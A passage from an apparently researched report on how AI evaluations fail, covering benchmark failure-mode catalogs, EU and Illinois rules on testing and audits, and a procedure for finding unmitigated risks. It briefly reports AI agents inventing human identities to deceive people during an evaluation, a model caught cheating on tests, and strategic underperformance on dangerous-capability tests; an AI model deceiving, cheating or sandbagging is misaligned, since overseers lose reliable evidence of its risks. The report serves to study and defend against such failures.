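The harm is just as uncertain. Stanford University (2025) describes how faulty benchmarks can promote weaker models and lead developers to spend money on the wrong ones. This is plausible, and some of it has probably happened, but none of the studies above traces an injury or the release of an unsafe system to a false test result. Running a test can itself cause harm, though that is a different problem from a false score. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how AI agents invented human identities to deceive people during a British government evaluation.

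The lack of harms traced to false evaluation results is only weak evidence that such results are harmless. Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells a patient having a stroke to rest at home. Investigators would look at the chatbot's answer and at whether a nurse should have stepped in. They might never ask why the hospital had trusted the chatbot, and if they did, the company that sold the chatbot would own the records that could expose a misleading test.

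## Catalogs of evaluation failures and their remedies

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a catalog of the ways AI benchmarks can mislead the people who rely on them. McGregor, Lu and colleagues collected its 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations by examining 26 popular benchmarks. Like a security catalog, BenchRisk pairs failures with measures against them, but its failures can occur without an attacker.

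### From threats to failure modes

McGregor and colleagues adapted a NIST process for assessing risks to computer systems, in which an organization lists the threats it faces. They replaced "threats" with "failure modes" because a threat implies that someone is acting against the organization. They define a benchmark failure mode as a way a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real-world decision.

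Deliberate and accidental failures both fit this definition. In failure mode 25, a developer puts the benchmark's evaluator inside the system being tested. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses a language model to judge whether answers are safe. A developer with a copy of that judge could use it to block every answer it marks as unsafe and get a perfect score. In failure mode 3, the people writing the test questions generate them with a language model, which may favor some of the tested models and penalize others. The writers may do this without meaning any harm or knowing which models benefit.

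Many of the early entries came from MLCommons. The team behind an earlier version of its safety benchmark had kept a list of "issues" and "fixes", and work on AILuminate uncovered many more failure modes. After McGregor and colleagues processed a handful of other sources, new entries became much rarer, which suggests that the list was fairly complete for question-and-answer tests. Benchmarks that place a model in a simulated environment raised so many new candidates that McGregor and colleagues left them for later, so BenchRisk's recall is probably lower for tests of agents.

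The catalog has an entry for failures that nobody has listed: "Benchmark production failed to account for an idiosyncratic failure mode." Its mitigations are mostly practices that make peer review easier, since reviewers may notice what the benchmark's creators missed. This is sensible, but a benchmark can earn credit for this entry while its flaw remains unknown.

### Points for removing risk

Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case, and its risk is severity times likelihood. A mitigation can lower either number, and a benchmark earns points for the risk its mitigations remove.

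Failure mode 46, for instance, is that developers can run a benchmark as many times as they like, which lets them adjust a model until its score improves. AILuminate's score for this entry works as follows:

1. The severity is 0.8 and the likelihood is 1, so the initial risk is 0.8.
2. AILuminate restricts testing on demand. McGregor and colleagues estimate that this cuts the likelihood by 0.7, leaving 0.3.
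3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
4. AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points.

WinoGrande, a public test of whether models can work out what a pronoun refers to, has no such restriction and earns nothing here.

If a benchmark has several mitigations for the same failure mode, their effects multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. McGregor and colleagues add up the points in each of five dimensions and convert the totals to a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means the benchmark has mitigated all the known risk.

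### Scores for 26 benchmarks

The medians below come from the individual scores that McGregor and colleagues published.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity | Whether scores stay meaningful over time | 5.5 | 75 |
| Correctness | Whether something biases the results | 42.5 | 77 |
| Comprehensiveness | Whether the questions cover what the benchmark claims to test | 43.5 | 59 |
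| Consistency | Whether chance has much effect on the results | 61 | 86 |
| Intelligibility | Whether users understand the results | 43.5 | 86 |

Longevity is by far the weakest dimension. Twenty of the 26 benchmarks score 11 or less, and six score zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the creators' goals. Most creators are academics who publish their data so others can reproduce their results, but developers can then train on that data. The two benchmarks with the highest longevity scores, AILuminate and the private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI, keep their test material confidential.

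AILuminate also has the highest average across the five dimensions, at 74, while the median average is 40. WinoGrande ranks third at 51, despite a longevity score of 4. For a hospital choosing a chatbot, a benchmark's lowest score may matter more than its average, because a benchmark with clear charts is still little help if the model has memorized its answers.

AILuminate's lead calls for some caution because at least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate, and the catalog drew many of its early entries from that project. The catalog's mitigations are therefore more likely to be ones AILuminate already uses. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which they studied the benchmarks could bias the scores, though they think some of the bias works against the benchmarks they studied first.

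### Mitigations that few benchmarks use

The paper lists 196 mitigations for 57 failure modes, an average of at least 3.4 each. Failure mode 3, about questions written by language models, has eight candidate mitigations, the best of which is for the benchmark's creators to write every question themselves. An entry can also have none, because during its work on AILuminate the team recorded failure modes whether or not anybody had found a mitigation. The paper does not give the number of mitigations for every entry, so some could have few or none despite the average.

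It does show where benchmarks fail to use the available mitigations. Failure mode 2 is that a benchmark defines its task too broadly to cover it properly. A creator could address this by claiming less, for example by saying that a set of exam questions measures performance on those questions rather than medical ability. Yet 16 of the 26 benchmarks have no mitigation for this failure, compared with eight that have none for an evaluator that judges answers poorly.

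BenchRisk records whether a mitigation exists separately from whether a benchmark uses it, so a user can see when a benchmark hasn't adopted an available remedy. This is an improvement on the coverage figures for ATT&CK, many of which count a technique as covered if any suitable control exists.

### How far to trust the scores

To check the scoring, five BenchRisk coauthors separately assessed BBQ, a test for social bias. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. They split four to one on 33 and three to two on 46. Two reviewers chosen at random would therefore agree about 79% of the time. But they would often agree by chance, so McGregor and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. They got 0.53, which they call moderate.

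That check covered only whether BBQ used each mitigation, not the severity of 0.8 for unlimited runs or the 0.7 reduction from restricting them. Both numbers are expert judgments. One could test such numbers by following many benchmarks for several years and recording which ones failed. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly recommends that safety benchmarks replace simple counts of failures with calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time.

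Multiplying the effects of mitigations assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a benchmark has two secrecy measures against a failure mode with severity 0.8, and each cuts the likelihood by 70%. Together they reduce the likelihood to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, for a score of 0.73. But if the organization then gives the questions to a paying partner, both measures could fail at once. If they always fail together, the second measure adds nothing and the correct score is 0.56. The faulty test of a hospital's two safeguards distorted the hospital's estimate of the danger in the same way.

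BenchRisk also depends on benchmark creators being honest. McGregor and colleagues expect creators to score their own benchmarks in future, because they know details that outsiders don't, and will not require them to provide evidence. Self-scoring should reduce errors caused by incomplete documentation, but it also allows malpractice. For example, a creator could claim to keep the questions secret while selling them to developers.

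### Selective reporting and skipped tests

BenchRisk can only partly account for a developer running a sound test ten times and reporting the best result. Under failure mode 46, a benchmark's creators get credit for limiting the number of runs. But if the questions are public, the developer can run the test on its own computers, where the creators can't count the attempts.

The catalog could include a more direct entry on selective reporting. Its stated scope includes all failure modes likely to give somebody a false idea of a language model's properties, and selective reporting clearly does that. As a mitigation, the creators could publish a score only with a record of every run.

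A test that was never run is harder to include in the catalog. If a vendor doesn't check whether its chatbot recognizes a stroke, there is no benchmark to score. The catalog would need entries about something larger than a benchmark, such as the decision to release a model, where one failure mode might be "developer releases the model without testing for a known danger". Currently, a hospital could find that every benchmark in the vendor's report scores well on BenchRisk and still not know that the most important test is missing.

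### An earlier catalog of risk sources

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) cover a much wider range of risks in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*. They wrote the catalog for people drafting safety standards for general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks) and placed its entries in the public domain so others could copy them.

Their schema has a feature that suits evaluation failures. A risk source is anything that could give rise to a risk, and they specify that it may be a way in which a measure falls short of its purpose. A test can therefore appear as a measure in one entry and as a source of risk in another. In the chapter on evaluations, the entries divide as follows:

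| Topic | Risk sources | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| General evaluation | 7 | 3 |
| Benchmarks | 10 | 12 |
| Red teaming | 0 | 4 |
| Auditing | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability (methods for explaining what a model does) | 6 | 6 |

The catalog doesn't explicitly link risk sources to measures, so readers have to infer the links and can easily get them wrong. Six of the risk sources are kinds of contamination, and five nearby measures aim to find, prevent or report it. But in one of the six, somebody translates the test into another language before it enters the training data. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that translation can hide the contamination from detection methods. A simple search for matching text would probably miss it, even though contamination overall appears well covered.

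Some other evaluation failures have no obvious matching measure. The catalog lists the risk that a language model acting as a judge may favor longer answers or its own answers. The closest measure is to use an AI model as an evaluator, which is what creates the problem. Another listed risk is that auditors may not disclose a risk they find, perhaps because they aren't allowed to. The two measures for auditing are to give early access to auditors whom the developer did not choose and to set precise goals for each audit, but neither would release an auditor from a confidentiality agreement.

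The entry closest to deliberate malpractice is in the chapter on AI agents. "Strategic underperformance on model evaluations" covers a model that does worse than it could on a test for dangerous abilities, so it seems safe to release. Gipiškis and colleagues note that developers may be responsible, and compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The measure listed after it is a type of benchmark that checks whether a model can tell it is being tested. This could help identify a model that might game a test, but it would do little about a developer who had arranged the poor result.

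### Keeping test questions secret

A simple remedy for contamination is to keep the test questions private so that nobody can train on them. McGregor and colleagues looked for evidence by comparing how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. The best score on the private version of ARC-AGI, measured from 2019 to mid-2024, rose more slowly than scores on the other six. They consider seven benchmarks far too few for a conclusion. ARC-AGI's puzzles may also have been harder for models even if they had been public.

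A private test can also become less reliable with repeated use. Competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on the private puzzles over four years, and the puzzles' creators suspect that this let competitors fit their systems to the test. Competitors could do this without seeing the questions, by keeping whatever changes raised their scores. Failure mode 46 covers unlimited runs, but these runs were limited, so McGregor and colleagues proposed a new entry.

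Holding back questions also makes other failures harder to find. Outsiders cannot look for mistakes in an answer key they cannot see, and researchers cannot easily reproduce the results. BetterBench, an earlier checklist of good practice for benchmarks, gives credit for accessible data, while BenchRisk gives credit for keeping data confidential. An ordinary risk-to-mitigation graph would record each practice as a mitigation without showing that the two conflict.

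### Declaring tests in advance

Preregistering a test means publishing the plan before seeing any results. A developer would name the model, the benchmark, the settings, the number of runs and the score it will report. This is meant to prevent selective reporting. A company that publishes the best of many private scores on Chatbot Arena can expect to gain from luck, but that expected gain falls to zero if it names one version beforehand.

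That result follows from the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether developers would keep to their plans. A company could run a public test privately, pick the version that did best, and only then register it. Preregistration is therefore more convincing when an independent organization holds the questions and logs every attempt. Readers would also have to compare the plan with the final report, since a missing result is easy to overlook.

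### Outside evaluators

Outside testers can uncover faults. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests, and BenchJack exposed flaws in other groups' benchmarks. These cases do not show how many faults outsiders miss, or how often a developer's own staff would have found the same ones.

Gipiškis and colleagues warn that developers may choose auditors from a narrow group, that auditors may have a financial reason not to publicize bad results, and that some auditors lack the skill or resources for the job. Their first remedy is to use auditors whom the developer does not select, which goes further than the European and American rules below.

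### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under its AI Act. The European Commission says that the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, and that most of the relevant companies have signed.

Under that chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company sends a report to the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. Several of the requirements address failures of evaluation:

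- The company must use state-of-the-art tests, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behavior.
- It must report all results relevant to the model's systemic risks, which are risks to society on a large scale, and explain how it ran and scored each test.
- It must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks.
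- It must leave a safety margin that takes account of the limits of its tests and how accurate similar assessments have been.

The duty to report all relevant results is the most direct remedy for selective reporting, although the company is the first to judge which results are relevant. The safety margin allows for tests that turn out to be wrong.

Five samples are enough to reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If a model cheated in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of n random samples shows it is:

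1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model cheats a quarter of the time, five samples have a 76% chance of including an example. If it cheats 5% of the time, the chance falls to 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples to reach 95%. Whoever reads the samples must also recognize the cheating. Samples from one run cannot show that the company left out nine other runs.

The code also requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing*, 2025). It addresses strategic underperformance by requiring methods that bring out as much of a model's ability as possible and limit any deception by the model, as the institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes.

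The code protects researchers who do testing after release against retaliation if they follow certain rules, and a company normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators hired before release must still follow existing confidentiality agreements in their reports, so an arrangement like METR's, in which OpenAI had to approve the report, might remain possible.

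The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models four months ago, on August 2, 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists powers that include obtaining a model to evaluate it and requiring a company to correct problems. The AI Office can also commission independent evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission says the AI Office had already held technical discussions with companies to improve how they assess risks, but this doesn't show whether evaluations became more accurate.

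### Audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than other American states by requiring independent audits of large AI developers. The audit requirement in its law, SB 315, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. The annual audits begin in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Neither California nor New York requires them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

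The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* deals with several of the auditing problems that Gipiškis and colleagues list. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be rehired the next year.

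An audit could catch some skipped tests, which BenchRisk cannot record. Each company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its duty to follow that framework. If the company promises in its framework to test for help with biological weapons and never runs the test, the auditor should report this. If it made no such promise, there may be nothing to report. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming compliance with companies' "own standards". The law does not require auditors to repeat the company's tests, so a faulty test could pass an audit if the company ran it as promised.

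The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that ran proper checks and still got a wrong result would probably be safe, while one that never looked for contamination would have a weaker defense. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the EU could fine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue up to $300 million.

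This law would give a hospital little protection. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a weapon. A chatbot that misses strokes would not qualify, even if its vendor had exaggerated its accuracy.

None of the audits is due before 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work. Their success may depend partly on employees, who could know about test runs the auditor never saw. Illinois protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents from retaliation if they report a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. An engineer who saw a colleague delete nine bad results on a test for weapons knowledge could report it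 through that channel.

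## How to search for unaddressed AI risks

The five-step procedure below looks for all three kinds of gap: unlinked risks, nominal coverage and unrepresented risks. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure on an AI catalog, so the evidence for it comes from studies of single steps, some in older fields such as software inspection.

### Step 1: Sort the unlinked risks

The team that maintains the catalog lists every risk with no linked mitigation. It should add any risk whose only link is to an entry like ATT&CK's M0816 or M1055, which advise that preventing an attack is ineffective or unwise. It then sorts the list into four groups, starting with those that are quickest to check:

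| Group | How the team recognizes it | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | The maintainers chose not to look for mitigations of this kind | Which other catalog deals with the risk |
| Deliberately left alone | Somebody considered a mitigation and rejected it | The reason |
| Known but not recorded | A search turns up a mitigation | The missing link |
| No mitigation known | A search turns up nothing | Who searched, where and when |

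Sorting can shorten the list a lot. Rahman and Williams found SP 800-53 controls with no linked attack technique, and the analysts' decisions about scope explained more than half of them. Virkud and colleagues studied ATT&CK techniques that had no commercial detection rule, and found likely reasons for nearly all of these gaps using only ATT&CK's own text.

AI catalogs will probably have many risks in the third group, because *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* found that many published mitigations do not name the risk they address. A search for the risk's name would miss these mitigations, so the team has to read their descriptions too. The reliability of the last group depends on the search, which should cover rules and procedures as well as software.

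### Step 2: Compare the catalog with real incidents

Next, the team collects reports of real AI failures and tries to assign each one to an entry. If a report fits nowhere, an entry may be missing.

In March 2026, *When AI Fails, What Works?* applied this method to MIT's taxonomy of mitigations. The researchers took 9,705 news articles from three collections of AI incidents: the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. They then worked in four stages:

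1. A language model, GPT-5-mini, read each article and extracted what people had done in response to the incident. About 6,900 articles described a response.
2. The model sorted these responses into draft categories, in batches of 2,000 incidents.
3. The researchers compared the drafts with MIT's 23 subcategories by hand, and grouped whatever did not match into nine new ones.
4. The model labeled the responses in each article with up to five of the resulting 32 subcategories.

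Two of the new subcategories, incident investigation and training and support, went into MIT's existing categories. The other seven needed four new categories:

| New category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Withdrawing a model, pausing a launch in one country |
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, fines |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, bans on buying a product |
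| Avoidance and denial | Rejecting responsibility for the harm |

The new subcategories received 9,629 of the 23,994 labels, or 40%. (The paper reports this as a 67% increase over the 14,365 labels in MIT's original subcategories.) So a large part of what people do after an AI incident had no subcategory in MIT's taxonomy. This makes sense because MIT built the taxonomy from documents that mainly advise AI developers, while many of the new responses come from courts and regulators.

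The coding is less convincing than the size of the corpus suggests. The researchers checked 300 random articles by hand and revised their prompts until they were satisfied, but report no statistic for agreement between coders. Changing the prompt moved each category's share by only 1–3%, so the model was consistent, but it could have made the same mistakes every time.

Some of the responses may also not be mitigations. The model extracted YouTube's apology, as well as its removal of more than 50 channels, from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. Denying responsibility does not make a harm less likely or less severe, so the fourth new category does not meet MIT's definition of a mitigation. Despite the paper's title, the researchers did not record whether the responses worked.

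A team looking for missing risks would classify actual failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to assign 9,001 incidents to MIT's 24 subdomains of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed almost perfectly with a human coder's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 out of a possible 1), so current models can evidently do this work consistently. But this agreement doesn't show that the subdomains cover every incident, because the codebook gives each incident one of the 24, and two coders can easily agree on the least bad choice for an incident that fits none of them.

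A better way to find risks that fit no existing category is to label the risks first and compare the labels with the categories afterward. For *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a language model labeled 100 mentions of AI risk in companies' annual reports without seeing the project's ten categories. It produced 107 labels for the 96 mentions it processed, and the researchers merged these into eight themes. Six themes matched existing categories. The other two, data governance and model ethics, had no direct match. The researchers found existing categories that were close and concluded that none was missing, though a stricter reader might have added a category for each.

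A more basic limit of incident reports is that many failures never become public incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that most policy definitions of an AI incident require actual harm, and that no system for recording near misses is widely adopted. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats incident databases as a lower bound for most kinds of harm because people underreport them. Companies seldom volunteer the information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported only 33.

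Evaluation failures are especially likely to go unnoticed because an inflated test score causes no immediate harm. The team can partly correct for this by coding research papers and audits as well as news reports. For example, Singh and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena describes selective reporting that might never have appeared in an incident database.

### Step 3: Compare catalogs and estimate what they all miss

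If two groups list risks independently, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many risks neither group found. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose one catalog has 40 risks, another has 30, and 15 appear in both. The first catalog therefore contains half of the second one's risks. If the second is a fair sample of all risks, the first should contain about half of those too, which makes the total about 80:

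estimated total = (risks in A × risks in B) ÷ risks in both = 40 × 30 ÷ 15 = 80

The two catalogs list 55 different risks between them (40 + 30 − 15), so both have missed about 25.

Safety engineers have tried this with hazards. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the hazard lists of two companies competing for a British military contract:

| | Midway through | At the end |
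|---|---|---|
| First company's hazards | 46 | 40 |
| Second company's hazards | 40 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Different hazards found | 64 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 84 | 47 |
| Estimated number missed | 20 | 1 |

The lists seem to have become almost complete. Part of the improvement came from the customer dropping some optional features. Without those features, the midway estimate of missed hazards would have been about 12. Nobody knows the true number of hazards, so the comparison cannot show whether the estimates were right.

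Software inspection provides a better check. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) tested the method on documents whose defects they already knew. Software professionals at NASA had searched the documents separately, and the researchers estimated the number of defects from the overlap between the inspectors' lists. The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, even the best version of the method had a typical error of more than 27%, and Briand and colleagues advise against using any version with fewer than four. With four or more, the best versions, which allow for some defects being easier to find than others, had a typical error of 5–16%.

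El Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using only two inspectors. In their simulations, a suitable version of the method led to better decisions than never reinspecting a document, though that is an easy standard to beat. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found that most of the research had evaluated the method and that experience of using it was still needed.

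*An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) attributes the low estimates to real inspections not fully meeting the method's assumptions. For example, everybody finds the easy defects, so the inspectors' lists overlap more than they would if all defects were equally hard to find.

AI catalogs have this problem too, and a worse one is that their authors copy from one another. Suppose the 30-risk catalog gains nine risks copied from the other catalog. It now lists 39 risks and the overlap grows to 24, so the estimated total falls to 40 × 39 ÷ 24 = 65. The two catalogs still list the same 55 risks between them, but the estimate of how many they both miss has dropped from 25 to 10.

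Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 64,116 model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) that had a section on risks. In 96% of them, that section exactly duplicated another card's. If two developers had copied the same section, their lists of risks would overlap completely, and the formula would give an estimate of zero missed risks.

Other errors make the estimate too high. If the team fails to recognize three of the 15 shared risks because the catalogs word them differently, the total rises from 80 to 100. In the military project, one company listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other just wrote "human error". The many overlapping entries in MIT's repository add to the work of matching risks. Using catalogs on different subjects would also make the total too high. ATLAS and BenchRisk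 would barely overlap, since ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems and BenchRisk covers faulty benchmarks.

The method also cannot count risks that fall outside both schemas. For example, two catalogs that cover only attacks could overlap perfectly and omit every accident. An estimate of zero missing risks therefore does not show that the catalogs are complete, though an estimate that many are missing is still a useful warning.

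A list of the unmatched risks is often more useful than a count of them. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares a new list of risks from AI agents at work with ten established classifications, and marks each risk as a full match, a partial match or no match. Operational failures have no match in eight of the ten classifications and strategic failures have none in seven, and the remaining matches are all partial. The maintainers of those classifications could consider adding both risks without estimating how many others are missing.

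### Step 4: Ask how each mitigation could fail

The team now goes through the mitigations, asks how each could fail, and enters each possible failure as a risk. For instance, the hospital checks its chatbot's answers against a reference text, but that text could be out of date, or the check might not work on answers in Spanish. Each of these risks needs its own mitigation, such as a yearly review of the text.

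Published research describes many weaknesses in mitigations. The literature review in *When AI Fails, What Works?* covers three common mitigations. Training a model on human feedback may hide bad behavior without removing it. Giving a model documents to consult helps only if the documents are accurate and current. Red teaming can find rare, serious flaws and still miss whole classes of risk. A catalog that lists these three mitigations could add each weakness as a risk.

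Some existing schemas can store the results. Gipiškis and colleagues count a measure's shortcomings as a source of risk, and a bow-tie diagram shows what could weaken each barrier. There is less evidence on how many important risks a team would find or overlook this way. The people who chose a mitigation may not be the best at imagining how it could fail, so someone else should probably do this.

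This step could continue indefinitely, because the new mitigations can fail too. The team can reasonably stop where another person or system would detect the failure before it did much harm. The team should start with the mitigations that other mitigations depend on, especially testing.

### Step 5: Test a sample of the links

The easiest test is to reread the two entries and ask whether the link makes sense. Allmendinger and colleagues did this for their matches between AI incidents and the risks companies had disclosed. Two coders independently reviewed 94 matches and found 89 (95%) valid. But almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A risk catalog could have the same weakness if its editors linked every risk to "responsible AI program". The team should therefore record both whether each link is valid and how specific it is.

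Trying the mitigation is the stronger test, but one trial may not be enough. The filter that Maiorano tested stopped every prompt injection in one experiment but only a fifth in another. Even if 30 randomly chosen links all pass, the failure rate in the whole catalog could still be nearly 10%. A random sample could also easily miss severe risks that have only one mitigation, so the team might add all of those.

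Some mitigations are hard to test. A team can attack a filter in an afternoon, but finding out whether a company protects whistleblowers could take years. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* points out that a mitigation's effectiveness depends on how well an organization implements it, so a good result at one hospital is only weak evidence that the mitigation will work at another.

### The best of ten runs

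Suppose a developer tests a medical chatbot for dangerous advice before selling it to a hospital. Each test run uses 200 new questions, and the chatbot's true rate of dangerous answers is 5%. The developer runs the test ten times in private and reports only the lowest rate, which would be about half the true rate by luck alone. A reviewer at the hospital then applies the five steps to a catalog that contains IBM's four entries on testing and links "dangerous advice" to the mitigation "test before release".

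1. The reviewer's list of unlinked risks does not include selective reporting, because the catalog has no entry for it. Dangerous advice counts as covered, thanks to the test.
2. The reviewer finds no incident report, since only the developer's staff know about the other nine runs. If an engineer leaked them, a coder who had to use MIT's subdomains would probably choose governance failure. A coder with free choice might write "selective reporting of test results" and notice that nothing in the catalog matches.
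3. The reviewer compares the catalog with BenchRisk and finds a partial match, the entry about developers running a benchmark as often as they like. This is a good hint, although that entry is about adjusting a model between runs. A capture–recapture estimate would not have pointed to this risk in particular.
4. The reviewer asks how "test before release" could fail. One fairly obvious answer is that the developer could repeat the test and report the best result. The reviewer adds this as a risk and links it to a new mitigation, a public log of every run. Since the developer could leave runs out of its own log, the reviewer specifies that an independent tester must keep it.
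5. Once the log exists, somebody checks it against the bills for the computing time that the tests used. If the bills show ten runs and the log shows one, the new link is only nominal. The hospital is unlikely to see those bills, so an auditor would have to do this.

The reviewer could find the whole problem at step 4 without a leak or another catalog. But this example favors step 4 because the failure is a flaw in a mitigation. For deepfake scams, incident reports would be a much better source. Rao and colleagues found that malicious use accounted for 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database, compared with 17% of the risks in MIT's repository and 4% of the risks developers mentioned in model cards.

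### What the search costs

The most predictable drawback is a longer catalog. If MIT's researchers thought of two ways for each of their 831 mitigations to fail, they would add 1,662 risks to the 1,725 already in the repository. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that classification is already laborious with the 314 types of risk in a taxonomy called AIR. To limit the catalog's growth, a team could record minor failures as notes on the mitigation and create a separate entry only when a failure could cause serious harm or affect several mitigations.

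A team in a hurry may also write vague entries. Rao and colleagues found risks such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion" in model cards. Almost any mitigation could help with a risk that broad, so it will soon look covered. Incidents that should have revealed a missing entry at step 2 will also be matched to it instead. They recommend that each entry at least state the situation in which the harm could occur. For example, a team could replace "testing may be unreliable" with "Developer reports the best of several safety-test runs and hides the rest."

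Finally, an unlinked risk can be trivial, though people may assume that any recorded gap is urgent. Its severity has to be judged separately, and experts may disagree. The two companies in the British project gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they had in common. For two hazards, one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the companies' designs explained most of the disagreements.

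Incident counts alone also can't establish how severe a gap is. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks in MIT's repository but 4% of recorded incidents, and Rao and colleagues think this is partly because slow harms are harder to trace and get less news coverage. The team should therefore write down how severe it thinks each gap is, and why. For example, the hospital might reasonably repair its faulty input filter, which its catalog already counts as a mitigation, before addressing its chatbot's spelling mistakes, which have no linked mitigation.
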